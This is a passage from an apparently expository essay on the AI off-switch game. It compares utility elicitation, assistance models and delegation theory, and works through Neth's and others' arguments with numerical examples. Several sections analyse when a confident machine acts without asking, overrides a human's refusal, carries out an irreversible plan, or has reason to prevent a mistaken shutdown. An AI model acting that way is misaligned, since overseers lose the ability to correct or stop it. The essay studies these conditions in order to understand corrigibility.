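2. It estimates how much the patient should expect to lose by following that strategy instead of the one that is best for her true utilities. If the loss is below a threshold, it recommends the strategy and stops.
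3. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest value of information and updates its probabilities on her answer.

Each question offers the patient a choice between some outcome for certain and a gamble, which gives the best outcome with probability $s$ and the worst outcome otherwise. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has 0, so her answer shows whether the utility $u$ of the certain outcome is above or below $s$. The question is worth

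$$P(u>s)\,V_{u>s} + P(u<s)\,V_{u<s} - V_0,$$

where $V_{u>s}$ and $V_{u<s}$ are the expected utilities of the best strategies after each answer. This is $V_1 - V_0$ for evidence with two possible results, and Chajewska and colleagues cite Ronald Howard's 1966 paper for the concept.

They also prove that the most valuable question about an outcome divides the possibilities at a point where two strategies are equally good. Rob's two strategies, booking and doing nothing, are equally good when Alice's utility from the hotel is 0, so his best question is whether she prefers the hotel to no hotel. Alice decides this when she presses the switch or leaves it alone. The value of this question is 8, which is also Rob's expected loss in step 2. By 2000, computer scientists had a program that would calculate $\Delta$ for the hotel and use it to decide whether to ask.

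Chajewska and colleagues tested their method on the recorded utilities of 51 women, estimating the prior from four-fifths of them and advising the rest. They tried two thresholds for stopping:

| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Average loss of utility (scale 0 to 1) | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss of utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

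The ranges cover mothers of different ages. The program usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it tended not to stop too early. But the answers came from previously recorded utilities, and Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge that people find such questions hard and often answer inconsistently.

Chajewska and colleagues credit Kim-Leng Poh and Eric Horvitz with discussing the value of refining utility information earlier, in 1993.

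### When one question is not enough

A program that evaluates each question separately can miss a series of questions that would be useful together. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with seven outcomes. One is safe and worth about 0.75 to the user. The other six form a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each, and the program assigns equal probability to each of the six neighbouring pairs being the one the user prefers. It can choose the safe outcome, or choose any neighbouring pair and get one of its two outcomes at random.

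If the program asks nothing, a pair is worth 0.35 on average, so it should choose the safe outcome, which is worth 0.75. If it asks about one outcome on the ring and learns that the user values it highly, two pairs are still possible. Choosing one yields 0.95 if it is the right pair and 0.5 if it is not, or 0.725 on average, which is less than 0.75. If the user does not value the outcome highly, the best pair is worth only 0.5. No single question can change the decision, so every question has a value of zero, and the method of Chajewska and colleagues would ask nothing.

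Yet if the answers are correct, at most three questions identify the pair, and the program can then expect 0.95. It needs 2.67 questions on average, for a total penalty of about 0.05 at Boutilier's rate of 0.02 per question. The series is therefore worth about 0.15 after the penalty, although its first question alone is worth nothing.

Boutilier treats the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a Markov decision process whose state the agent cannot see directly. The hidden state is the user's utility function. The program can ask a question, which carries a penalty and may produce a wrong answer, or it can make a final decision, which ends the process. In his early results, the program sometimes went in loops or asked nonsensical questions because it only approximated each question's value.

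In both elicitation models, the program is uncertain about the user's utility and chooses between asking her and deciding. In either model, the user cannot stop the program's decision, and the program cannot prevent her from answering. Boutilier briefly considers users who might conceal their preferences from a system that pursues its own profit, but leaves that case for later work.

### Averaging over utility functions

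Uncertainty about preferences raises one difficulty that uncertainty about wells does not. Multiplying a person's utility function by a positive number leaves her preferences unchanged. But if a machine is unsure which of several utility functions she has, multiplying just one of them can change the average, and with it the machine's choice.

Suppose Rob thinks that the hotel is equally likely to be worth 30 or −20 to Alice. Booking averages 5, so without asking he would book, and $\Delta$ is 10. If the utilities in the second case are multiplied by 3, −20 becomes −60. Booking then averages −15, so without asking he would do nothing, and $\Delta$ is 15. The scaling doesn't change Alice's preferences in either case.

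Chajewska and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every patient's best outcome a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0. Boutilier notes that averaging over utility functions requires assumptions of this kind, and suggests that readers bothered by them think of the utilities as money.

The choice of scale matters less for Theorem 1 in the off-switch game. It affects how much a machine would sacrifice to keep its switch, but not whether deferring is best, because rescaling a case never changes whether the hotel is good or bad for Alice.

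### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that helped Microsoft Outlook users schedule meetings. When a user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability $p$ that she wanted to make an appointment. It then had the same three kinds of move as the machine in the off-switch game: it could open her calendar and fill in the details, ask whether she wanted this, or do nothing.

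Horvitz assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each move, both for the case where the user wants the service and for the case where she does not. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

| LookOut's move | User wants an appointment | User does not | Best when $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | below 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.9 | between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0.1 | above 0.8 |

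The program picks the move with the highest expected utility. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when

$$0.4p + 1(1-p) = 0.8p + 0.9(1-p),$$

which gives $p = 0.2$. The same calculation for asking and opening the calendar gives 0.8. If LookOut could not ask, it would open the calendar whenever $p$ was above 0.6. At that point, asking is worth 0.84 and the other two moves 0.64 each.

The thresholds depend on the situation. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, so the 0.4 might fall to 0.2, and LookOut should then ask whenever $p$ is above about 0.14. It should need more confidence before it interrupts someone concentrating on another task.

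Theorem 1 is the special case in which asking does not bother the user. If the user also always answers correctly, asking is worth 1 in both columns, and the program should ask unless it is already certain. The only reason LookOut sometimes acts without asking is that a question takes some of the user's time and attention.

Horvitz gives the question two utilities of its own, which come from default settings or from the user, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the value of asking from what the user would answer. LookOut's users could dismiss an offer with "go away", switch to a mode in which the program acted only when they clicked on it, or set the two thresholds themselves. Horvitz's calculation does not cover any action LookOut could take to remove these controls, but in the off-switch game, acting without asking includes disabling the switch.

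### Helping with a hidden goal

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, consider an assistant that learns by watching instead of asking. A human has a goal, such as cooking a particular dish or finding a folder on a computer. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the human does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. It tries to maximise the human's total reward, which depends on the goal.

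This hidden-goal model satisfies all three of Russell's principles. Fern and colleagues published a first version in 2007. The idea of a shared payoff is older, since economists working on team theory had studied groups whose members have a common objective but different information.

Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best assistance is PSPACE-complete in general, even when every action has a predictable effect. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no efficient general solution, so Fern and colleagues study a simpler version in which the assistant offers a "helper action" before each of the human's moves. The human accepts the offer if it is helpful, which earns a bonus of 1, and otherwise ignores it without penalty.

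In this version, a simple policy that considers only the next step does almost as well as an assistant that knows the goal. The expected shortfall is at most the entropy of the assistant's prior over goals, a measure of how uncertain it is. With eight equally likely folders, the entropy is 3 bits, so the assistant misses at most three bonuses on average. In tests with people in two game-like environments, assistants built on the general framework substantially reduced users' work.

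The human's freedom to ignore a helper action resembles a veto, but it depends on the assumption that unhelpful offers never do harm. In the general model, the assistant's actions can make things worse, and the human has no switch to stop them. She also follows a fixed rule, which may not be a good one, so she does not choose her actions to teach or restrain the assistant.

### What the off-switch game added

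| Model | Whose utility is unknown | Source of information | Can someone overrule the first chooser? | Can the first chooser prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive utility | The chooser's own | Her experience | No | – |
| Preference for flexibility | The chooser's own, in future | Her later taste | Her later self picks from the menu | Yes, by choosing a smaller menu |
| Utility elicitation | A user's | Answers to questions | No | – |
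| LookOut | A user's | Emails and answers | Users can decline or dismiss the service | Not in the model |
| Hidden-goal assistance | A human's | The human's actions | She can ignore help in the simpler version | No |
| Off-switch game | A human's | Her decision about the switch | Yes | Yes |

Earlier models had therefore applied the value of information to another person's preferences before the off-switch game did. The combination in the last row was new, at least compared with these models. It gives the value of a question a second use, as the most a machine should give up to keep a person able to answer. This use follows directly from the method of Chajewska and colleagues, but their program has no way to silence the patient, so they use the value of a question only to decide what to ask and when to stop.

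The patient's answer also has less power than Alice's, because the program still chooses the strategy after hearing it.

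## Deferring to a person compared with learning from them

The value-of-information theorem applies only to choosers who are still free to choose after hearing the answer, as the prenatal testing program is. Rob gives up that freedom when he defers to Alice. He books the hotel if she says yes and does nothing if she says no, whatever he concludes from her answer.

Neth bases one of his two arguments against the off-switch result on the difference between deferring to Alice and learning from her. The other is that a machine may not value information at all. The difference has no effect if Alice's answers always match her preferences, but if her answers might be wrong, Rob can have good reason to listen to her and still do better by not letting her decide.

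### An answer that may be wrong

In Neth's example, Rob is more confident. He considers every utility between −10 and 90 equally likely, so he is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, she approves 90 per cent of the time and gains 45 on average when she does, so deferring has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The incentive to defer is 0.5, so Theorem 1 holds here.

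Now suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), however much she stands to gain or lose. Deferring is then worth

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\varepsilon.$$

The first term comes from hotels that she would like and approves, and the second from hotels that she would dislike but approves by mistake. Deferring is better than booking only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent. At 2 per cent, deferring is worth 39.68, and Rob does better to book without asking.

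Suppose instead that Rob could hear Alice's answer and then choose freely. At an error rate of 2 per cent, he hears a no 11.6 per cent of the time. Of this, 9.8 points come from cases where she dislikes the hotel and 1.8 from cases where she would like it but answers wrongly. After a no, Rob thinks it 84 per cent likely that she dislikes the hotel. But she loses only 5 on average if she dislikes it and gains 45 if she likes it, so booking is still worth about 2.8. Rob therefore books whatever she answers, and the expected value is 40, the same as if he had not asked.

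Neth points out that Rob meets every condition of the value-of-information theorem here. The theorem holds because the information has a value of 0, which is not negative. Deferring leaves Rob 0.32 worse off because he gives up the option to book after a no.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a person pressing the off switch from a lightning strike because the person's action is correlated with their preferences. That correlation also holds in Neth's example, where Alice's "no" raises the probability that she dislikes the hotel from 10 to 84 per cent. The correlation makes her answer informative, but it does not make obeying her the best policy.

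How much error Rob can tolerate depends on his beliefs. Let $G = E[\max(U,0)]$ and $L = E[\max(-U,0)]$, the two averages from the proof of Theorem 1. With error rate $\varepsilon$, the incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \min(G,L) - \varepsilon\,(G+L).$$

In the earlier example, the doubtful Rob's range ran from −40 to 60. This gives $G = 18$ and $L = 8$, so he gains from deferring as long as Alice errs less than 31 per cent of the time. If his range ran from −1 to 99, he could accept only about one wrong answer in 10,000. As Neth says, for any error rate above zero there is a Rob confident enough not to defer.

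Alice's answers could be wrong for several reasons. Neth mentions a noisy channel that turns some of her yeses into noes, which engineers could perhaps fix. She might also lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or mislead Rob for strategic reasons. Designers could try to build a machine that ignores these possibilities, but Neth doubts that this would work, because many tasks require an accurate model of how people behave. His example is the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate with and betray one another. A machine that assigned zero probability to misleading answers would do badly at such tasks, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone would deploy it where it mattered.

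### Information minus the loss from being bound

Let $V_0$ be the value of the best choice without asking, $V_1$ the value of hearing the answer and then choosing freely, and $D$ the value of deferring. Then

$$\Delta = D - V_0 = (V_1 - V_0) - (V_1 - D).$$

The first bracket is the value of the information in the answer, which the theorem guarantees is never negative. The second is the loss from being bound by the answer, which is also never negative because a machine that is free to choose can always do what the answer would have required. The identity only adds and subtracts $V_1$, so it holds whether or not the person is reliable and for any number of actions.

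In the off-switch game, the loss from being bound is

$$V_1 - D = P(\text{yes})\max(-E[U\mid\text{yes}],\,0) + P(\text{no})\max(E[U\mid\text{no}],\,0).$$

It adds up what the machine gives up by obeying answers that it would rather override. For the confident Rob, the parts are:

| Alice's error rate | Deferring | Learning, then choosing | Value of information | Loss from being bound | Incentive to defer, $\Delta$ |
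|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.50 | 40.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 40.09 | 40.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2% | 39.68 | 40.00 | 0 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| 5% | 38.45 | 40.00 | 0 | 1.55 | −1.55 |

No row has both a positive value of information and a positive loss from being bound. To see why, compare deferring with acting at once. The two have the same result after a yes and differ only after a no, when deferring yields 0 and acting yields $U$. Hence

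$$D - E[U] = -P(\text{no})\,E[U\mid\text{no}].$$

Deferring is strictly better than acting exactly when $E[U\mid\text{no}]$ is negative, that is, when a machine free to choose would stop after hearing a no. If the machine expects the action to be good and Alice errs less than half the time, a yes can only make the action look better, so the machine would act after a yes. Under these conditions, deferring is strictly better than acting exactly when the machine would follow her answer even if it were free to ignore it.

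The limit of one half matters. Suppose someone gives the doubtful Rob the wrong answer 90 per cent of the time. If he is free to choose, he does the opposite of what she says and expects 15.4, compared with 10 for booking without asking, so her answers are worth 5.4 to him. If he must defer to her, he expects −5.4. The loss from being bound is therefore 20.8, and $\Delta$ is −15.4.

The equivalence also depends on there being only two outcomes to choose between. Suppose the doubtful Rob again has the option of a shorter stay, worth half the full stay plus a bonus for getting home sooner, but the bonus is now 12 instead of 10. Without asking, he would book the short stay, which is worth 17. Proposing the full stay to a reliable Alice is worth 18, so deferring is better by 1. Yet Rob would not willingly obey a no, because the short stay would still be worth 2 on average, which is better than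 doing nothing. Alice's answer would be worth 1.8 to him if he were free to act on it, but he loses 0.8 of that by being bound to stop after a no.

### Binding and non-binding answers

Pressing an off switch could cut the machine's power, which makes the human's answer binding, or it could send the machine a message to take into account. Neth notes that the original game gives the same result for both designs, because a reliable human's answer is always worth following. The results differ when the human's answers can mislead. A confident Rob then has a reason to avoid asking if the switch is binding. If it isn't, he has no objection to asking, but he may book even after the human says no.

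Alice gets the hotel in both cases. A non-binding switch therefore restores the guarantee that the machine will listen, but not the guarantee that it will stop. If the machine does not value information, it might not listen either.

This limits what people gain from making the switch binding. When a machine proposes a single action and expects it to be good, it will strictly prefer to keep a binding switch only if it would also have obeyed a non-binding one. A binding switch gives people extra control only when the machine would otherwise have overridden them, which is also when it has a reason to disable the switch.

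### When to let an expert decide

Philosophers have studied a similar question about expert opinion. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that deferring to an expert means preferring, for any decision, to have the expert's probabilities guide the choice instead of one's own. They call this condition Value and compare it to granting someone power of attorney. The expert can also be the chooser herself after she has seen some evidence, in which case the condition becomes the inequality in the value-of-information theorem, $V_1 \ge V_0$.

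Under an older principle called Reflection, someone who learns an expert's probabilities should adopt them. Dorst and colleagues reject it as a general account because it rules out deferring to experts who are unsure that their own opinions deserve deference. Suppose a client thinks two possibilities, $a$ and $b$, equally likely. The expert gives $a$ a probability of 0.9 if $a$ is true, and gives $b$ a probability of 0.8 if $b$ is true. The expert is closer to the truth than the client either way, so the client should let the expert make any decision that depends on $a$ and $b$. But if she learned that the expert gave $a$ a probability of 0.9, she could work out that $a$ was true and should be certain of it.

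In place of Reflection, they offer a condition they call Total Trust. Suppose the client learns only that the expert's estimate of some quantity $X$ is at least $t$. Her own estimate should then be at least $t$ as well:

$$E_{\text{client}}\big[X \mid E_{\text{expert}}[X] \ge t\big] \ge t \quad\text{for every } X \text{ and } t.$$

The same must hold in the other direction for low estimates. Dorst and colleagues prove that a client satisfies Total Trust exactly when she satisfies Value.

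Their theorem covers every decision, but the off-switch game needs it for only one. Let $X$ be $U$, Alice's utility from the hotel, and let $t$ be 0. A yes means that she puts her utility at 0 or more. Trusting her for this $X$ and $t$ requires $E[U\mid\text{yes}] \ge 0$ and $E[U\mid\text{no}] \le 0$, the same conditions under which Rob is willing to follow either answer. Half of their proof uses the same kind of choice, between an uncertain quantity and a fixed amount, to show that anyone who fails Total Trust will sometimes do better by deciding for themselves. The equivalence in the off-switch game is thus a special case of a general result about experts.

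The confident Rob expects Alice to be right about the hotel 98 per cent of the time, while his own guess that she will like it is right only 90 per cent of the time. He still does not trust her in the relevant sense, because her rare mistakes are mostly refusals of hotels she would enjoy, and these lose more value than her correct refusals save.

Dorst and colleagues add that most deference in practice is limited to certain questions. People trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain, but not about whether to throw out old bananas. The paper defines versions of its conditions for a single question, but leaves open whether Total Trust about a question always justifies handing over every decision that depends on it. Rob's trust has to be narrower still, because at an error rate of 2 per cent he can reasonably defer to Alice about a hotel he has doubts about, but not about one he feels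 sure she will like.

Trusting an expert enough to hand over a decision does not make handing it over the best option. In an example from the essay *Local Trust*, a forecaster who is better than her client in every respect gives a 75 per cent chance of rain, and the client, on hearing this, estimates 70 per cent. Suppose the client can buy, for 0.72, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The forecaster would buy it on the client's behalf. The client, having heard the forecast, would expect to lose 0.02 by buying it, so she would decline. She prefers the forecaster's choices to those she would make unaided, so $D \ge V_0$, but she expects to do better still by hearing the forecast and deciding for herself, so $V_1 \ge D$.

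### Delegation in organisations

Value assumes that the expert chooses with the client's interests in mind. Economists who study delegation usually drop this assumption. In their models, a manager (the principal) has the right to decide, and an expert (the agent) knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström started this line of research in the late 1970s by asking how much discretion the manager should give the expert. In the off-switch game, Rob corresponds to the manager, because he has a decision he can hand over, and Alice corresponds to the expert, because she has information he lacks.

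Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares a manager handing a decision to an expert with her asking the expert for advice. He finds that she should hand it over unless their conflict of interest is large compared with her uncertainty. An example with illustrative numbers shows why. The best action for the manager is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and she loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the best one. The expert knows the best action but wants one that is 0.1 higher.

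- If she lets him decide, the action is always 0.1 too high, and she loses 0.01.
- If she asks for advice and decides herself, she cannot take an exact figure at face value, because he would inflate it. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the number is above or below 0.3. She then chooses 0.15 or 0.65 and loses about 0.031 on average.

The cut-off is 0.3 because an expert who sees 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the decision-maker's two choices, so he gains nothing by misreporting.

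Dessein also finds that a manager who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who gives it up. Neither result carries over to two parties who share a payoff and agree on the probabilities. An unbiased expert reports the number exactly, so the manager loses nothing by either method. Her power to overrule him cannot hurt her, because it gives him no reason to change his advice.

Models of a choice between accepting and rejecting a project come closer to the off-switch game. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, study a manager who has no evidence of her own and an expert who has imperfect evidence and leans towards acceptance. They show that advice and delegation have the same outcome whenever the advice is informative, because the manager follows it, and that advice is strictly better when it is not, because she is better off keeping the decision. The off-switch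 game has the same pattern, which does not depend on the conflict of interest and so also holds when the parties share a payoff. For a manager who has evidence of her own, Garfagnini and colleagues compare advice with a form of delegation in which she still decides alone whenever that evidence is strong in either direction. Asking the expert for a bare yes or no is then worth the same to her as delegating, and advice is strictly better only because the expert can tell her more than that.

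Their model also helps to explain Neth's result. The expert knows that his evidence is imperfect and combines it with a prior that he shares with the manager before he recommends anything. If he had no bias, she would never want to override his recommendation. Suppose that Alice behaved like this, so that her 2 per cent error was in her first impression of the hotel, and she knew about it and shared Rob's prior. She would say yes despite a bad impression, because she would realise that it was not reason enough to refuse. Rob could not then lose by deferring to her. Neth's result needs either an error that nobody corrects for, such as garbled speech or a lie, or a human whose beliefs differ from the machine's, and both are possible even when the human and the machine share a payoff.

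Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide, which they call formal authority, from effective control over the decision, which they call real authority. A manager who knows little about a project keeps formal authority but will approve whatever a well-informed subordinate suggests, so the subordinate has real authority. Let $q_m$ and $q_e$ be the probabilities that the manager and the expert learn what each project is worth. The manager's favourite project is worth $B$ to her, and the expert's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ is at most 1. If the two probabilities stay fixed, she gains

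$$q_m\,q_e\,(1-\alpha)\,B$$

by keeping formal authority. It matters only when both parties are informed and want different projects.

Aghion and Tirole's main finding is that giving a subordinate formal authority increases the subordinate's incentive to gather information but reduces the manager's control. If the parties agree completely, $\alpha$ is 1 and the formula gives 0. The equations for how hard each party investigates also become the same whether or not the manager hands over formal authority. So the trade-off disappears when the payoff is shared, although the distinction between formal and real authority remains useful. A machine that would follow Alice's answer without being bound by it has already given her real authority. In the two-option game with a reliable enough Alice, these are the only cases in which the machine strictly gains by giving her formal authority too. The model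 is of little use for Neth's example because it leaves out differences in competence and assumes that the parties know the payoffs either perfectly or not at all.

Some questions about authority remain nontrivial even when payoffs are shared. In *Delegation as a signal*, Franaszek (2021) studies a manager and an expert who want exactly the same thing but cannot communicate fully, because the manager has knowledge he cannot put into words. The manager can convey some of that knowledge by handing the decision to the expert.

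### Should a machine defer to unreliable answers?

A referee for Neth's paper objected that a machine that doubts whether an answer reflects someone's preferences should not always follow that answer. Neth accepts that Rob is in a sense rational not to defer. If the confident Rob's beliefs are accurate, people like Alice gain 0.32 on average when he books without asking, and requiring him to always ask would make them slightly worse off.

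He replies that this defence depends on Rob's prior being reasonable. The off-switch game was appealing because designers cannot write down a correct reward function and, if the machine always defers, do not have to. Neth thinks a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. When answers are misleading, the prior determines whether the machine defers, so the designers face the original difficulty again. He finds it "cold comfort" that the machine still has an incentive to listen if it may then ignore what it hears.

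The two versions of Rob show what is at stake. Suppose that Alice errs 2 per cent of the time, and that either Rob may have the wrong beliefs about the hotel. Her average utility is then:

| | Her utility is really between −40 and 60 | Her utility is really between −10 and 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful Rob (believes −40 to 60) defers | 17.48 | 39.68 |
| Confident Rob (believes −10 to 90) books without asking | 10 | 40 |

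When the confident Rob is wrong, Alice loses 7.48 per booking, although he calculates that he is saving her 0.32. If her answers were perfectly reliable, he would defer despite his mistaken beliefs, and she would get 18. Theorem 1 requires only that the prior give some probability to both a good and a bad result. An error rate of 2 per cent in her answers is enough to remove this protection against his mistaken beliefs.

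The table also suggests that Neth overstates how exact the prior must be. When a doubtful Rob is wrong, Alice loses only 0.32, less than a twentieth of what she loses when a confident Rob is wrong. To get deference, designers need a prior under which $L/(G+L)$ is greater than her error rate, not the true distribution of her utility, and in this example she loses little if they err on the side of doubt. A reward function has no comparable safe direction in which to err. But the inequality has to hold for every action the machine considers, including those about which it has good reason to be confident.

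Neth is most concerned about such actions when they cannot be undone. His example, from Russell's book, is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine that is very confident in the plan, and allows for a small chance that people's answers will mislead it, will carry out the plan without asking. Neth argues that even if machines deferred in nearly all cases, a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic. He also sees no good reason to think that failures would be extremely rare, since people often give misleading signals about what they want. A designer cannot keep the machine uncertain just by starting it with a broad prior, because its beliefs will narrow as it learns.

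## Human mistakes and the cost of asking

Neth's Alice gives the wrong answer equally often whether she has much or little at stake. People usually judge better when a choice matters more to them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume this when they add human mistakes to the off-switch game. They begin with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. There is little uncertainty about what the car should do, and the toddler could not tell whether it was driving badly, so they think it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

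### The noisily rational human

Their noisily rational human lets an action of utility $U$ go ahead with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

The number $\beta$ (beta) measures how unreliable she is. If $U$ is 0, she is equally likely to approve the action or stop it. If $U$ equals $\beta$, she approves it 73 per cent of the time, and if it equals $5\beta$, more than 99 per cent of the time. As $\beta$ approaches 0, her chance of making a mistake approaches 0, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, that chance approaches one half.

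Mistakes of this kind reduce Rob's incentive to defer much less than the kind Neth considers. When Alice has a $\beta$ of 2 and the confident Rob considers every utility between −10 and 90 equally likely, she answers wrongly 2.8 per cent of the time. That is more than twice the error rate at which Neth's Rob stops deferring. Yet Rob's incentive to defer is 0.44, compared with 0.50 if she never erred, because nearly all her mistakes concern hotels that make little difference to her. If Rob's range ran from −1 to 99, he would still rather book without asking, but he would gain only 0.03 by doing so.

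This result depends on people being reliable whenever the stakes are high. That is plausible for hotels but much less so for a complicated plan with large effects, which may be hard to judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only a very simple kind of human error.

### Theorem 2

Suppose again that the machine's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer as

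$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and measures how strongly the human's choice responds to utility. $C$ is the event that she overrides the machine's best guess. If $\mu$ is positive, the machine would act without her, so she overrides it by pressing the switch. If $\mu$ is negative, it would switch itself off, and she overrides it by letting the action go ahead.

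The proof rests on an identity for normal distributions that statisticians call Stein's lemma:

$$E[\pi(U)\,U] = \mu\,E[\pi(U)] + \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)].$$

The left side is the value of deferring. If $\mu$ is positive, acting at once is worth $\mu$, and subtracting this from the value of deferring leaves $\sigma^2E[\pi'(U)] - \mu(1-E[\pi(U)])$, where $1-E[\pi(U)]$ is the probability that she presses the switch. If $\mu$ is negative, switching off is worth 0, so there is nothing to subtract, and $\mu E[\pi(U)]$ equals $-|\mu|\Pr(C)$.

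The second term is what the machine would lose if her overrides were random. The first term, the covariance between her approval and $U$, is what the machine gains because they are not random. It grows with the machine's uncertainty and with her sensitivity to the action's value. If people were on average more likely to press the switch for better actions, the first term would be negative and the machine would never defer.

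The logistic curve leaves averages that need numerical integration. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, use a similar curve that gives exact answers. Their human perceives each option's utility with a normally distributed error and picks the one that seems better. If switching off is worth exactly 0 and the error in her comparison has standard deviation $\tau$ (tau), then with $s = \sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$,

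$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right) - |\mu|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\mu|}{s}\right).$$

Let $\tau$ be 15, so that she wrongly stops an action worth 15 to her about one time in six. Two machines both expect their action to be worth 10, but one is much less certain of it:

| | Doubtful machine, $\sigma = 20$ | Confident machine, $\sigma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from her responsiveness, $\sigma^2E[\pi']$ | 5.89 | 0.52 |
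| Probability that she overrides it, $\Pr(C)$ | 34.5% | 26.4% |
| Loss if overrides were random, $\lvert\mu\rvert\Pr(C)$ | 3.45 | 2.64 |
| Incentive to defer, $\Delta$ (rounded separately) | 2.45 | −2.12 |
| $\Delta$ if she never erred | 3.96 | 0.04 |

The doubtful machine defers, while the confident one acts. If the human never errs, $\tau$ is 0 and both $s$ and $\sigma^2/s$ equal $\sigma$, so the formula reduces to the earlier one for perfect information. The logistic version has the same limit. As $\beta$ shrinks, the curve becomes a step at 0, and its average slope approaches the machine's probability density at that point, $\varphi(\mu/\sigma)/\sigma$. If she instead decides by coin toss, $\Delta$ is $-|\mu|/2$. A machine with $\mu = 0$ defers however noisy she is, because acting on its own best guess has an expected value of 0.

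A decision analyst would treat her judgement as an imperfect survey. If the machine could see her impression of the action's utility, error included, and then choose freely, the textbook value of that survey would be the normal loss formula with $\sigma^2/s$ in place of $\sigma$. This is 2.59 for the doubtful machine and practically nothing for the confident one. The 0.14 difference between 2.59 and 2.45 arises because she presses the switch whenever her impression is below 0, while someone who allowed for her own errors and shared the machine's prior would press only when it was below −5.6. For the confident machine's action the right cut-off is −90, so she should almost never press, and the whole loss of 2.12 comes from her acting on impressions she ought to discount.

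### Five statistics

Theorem 2 needs normal beliefs. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues drop that assumption and reduce the machine's choice to five numbers:

- the probability $p$ that the action is good for the human, meaning $U \ge 0$
- its average utility $e_+$ if it is good
- its average utility $e_-$ if it is bad
- the probability $r_+$ that she decides correctly if it is good
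- the probability $r_-$ that she decides correctly if it is bad

Switching off is worth 0, acting is worth $pe_+ + (1-p)e_-$, and deferring is worth

$$p\,r_+\,e_+ + (1-p)(1-r_-)\,e_- .$$

A machine that expects the action to be good should therefore defer when the harm prevented by the human's correct refusals, $r_-(1-p)|e_-|$, exceeds the benefit lost to her mistaken refusals, $(1-r_+)pe_+$. In Neth's example, she is equally likely to refuse a good action and to allow a bad one.

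Wängberg and colleagues overstate their result when they present the five numbers as sufficient for any pattern of human error. Their calculation multiplies the probability of a correct decision by the average utility of all good actions, or of all bad ones. That works if the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the action is good or bad, but it fails if mistakes cluster around small stakes. For the confident Rob and an Alice with a $\beta$ of 2, the numbers are $p = 0.9$, $e_+ = 45$, $e_- = -5$, $r_+ = 0.985$ and $r_- = 0.863$. The calculation gives an incentive to defer of −0.19, but the correct value is 0.44. For the noisily rational human, the machine has to average utility over the actions she approves, which depends on the whole curve $\pi$.

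### Paying for the question

If a question costs the human $c$ in time and attention, deferring is worth $c$ less and the machine should ask only when

$$\Delta > c.$$

The driller uses the same rule to decide whether to buy a survey, and Horvitz's LookOut already used it to decide whether to ask users what they wanted. The doubtful machine should ask if a question costs 1 but not if it costs 3. For the confident machine, even an answer from someone who never errs is worth only 0.04, so it should not ask if a question costs more than that.

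Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, study this cost together with two other assumptions of the off-switch game, a rational human and a single round. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games.) Their machine can propose plans that specify what it will do after each possible answer. Long plans are hard to evaluate, so they expect people to make more mistakes about them, which gives the machine more reason to ignore a shutdown command. The machine could avoid this by asking about one small step at a time, but then the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of steps. They imagine a household robot that, before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate, asks whether it should shut off. It would do nothing its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. The best machine in their model sometimes acts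 without asking.

A machine that skips a question because of the cost of asking is not obviously incorrigible. Freedman and Gleave point out that it still values feedback and still shuts off when someone tells it to. The cost of asking gives it no reason to disable the switch, because an unprompted press provides the same information without that cost. A machine that expects a mistaken press, however, does have a reason to prevent one. The original game cannot distinguish skipping the question from disabling the switch, because it represents both as acting at once.

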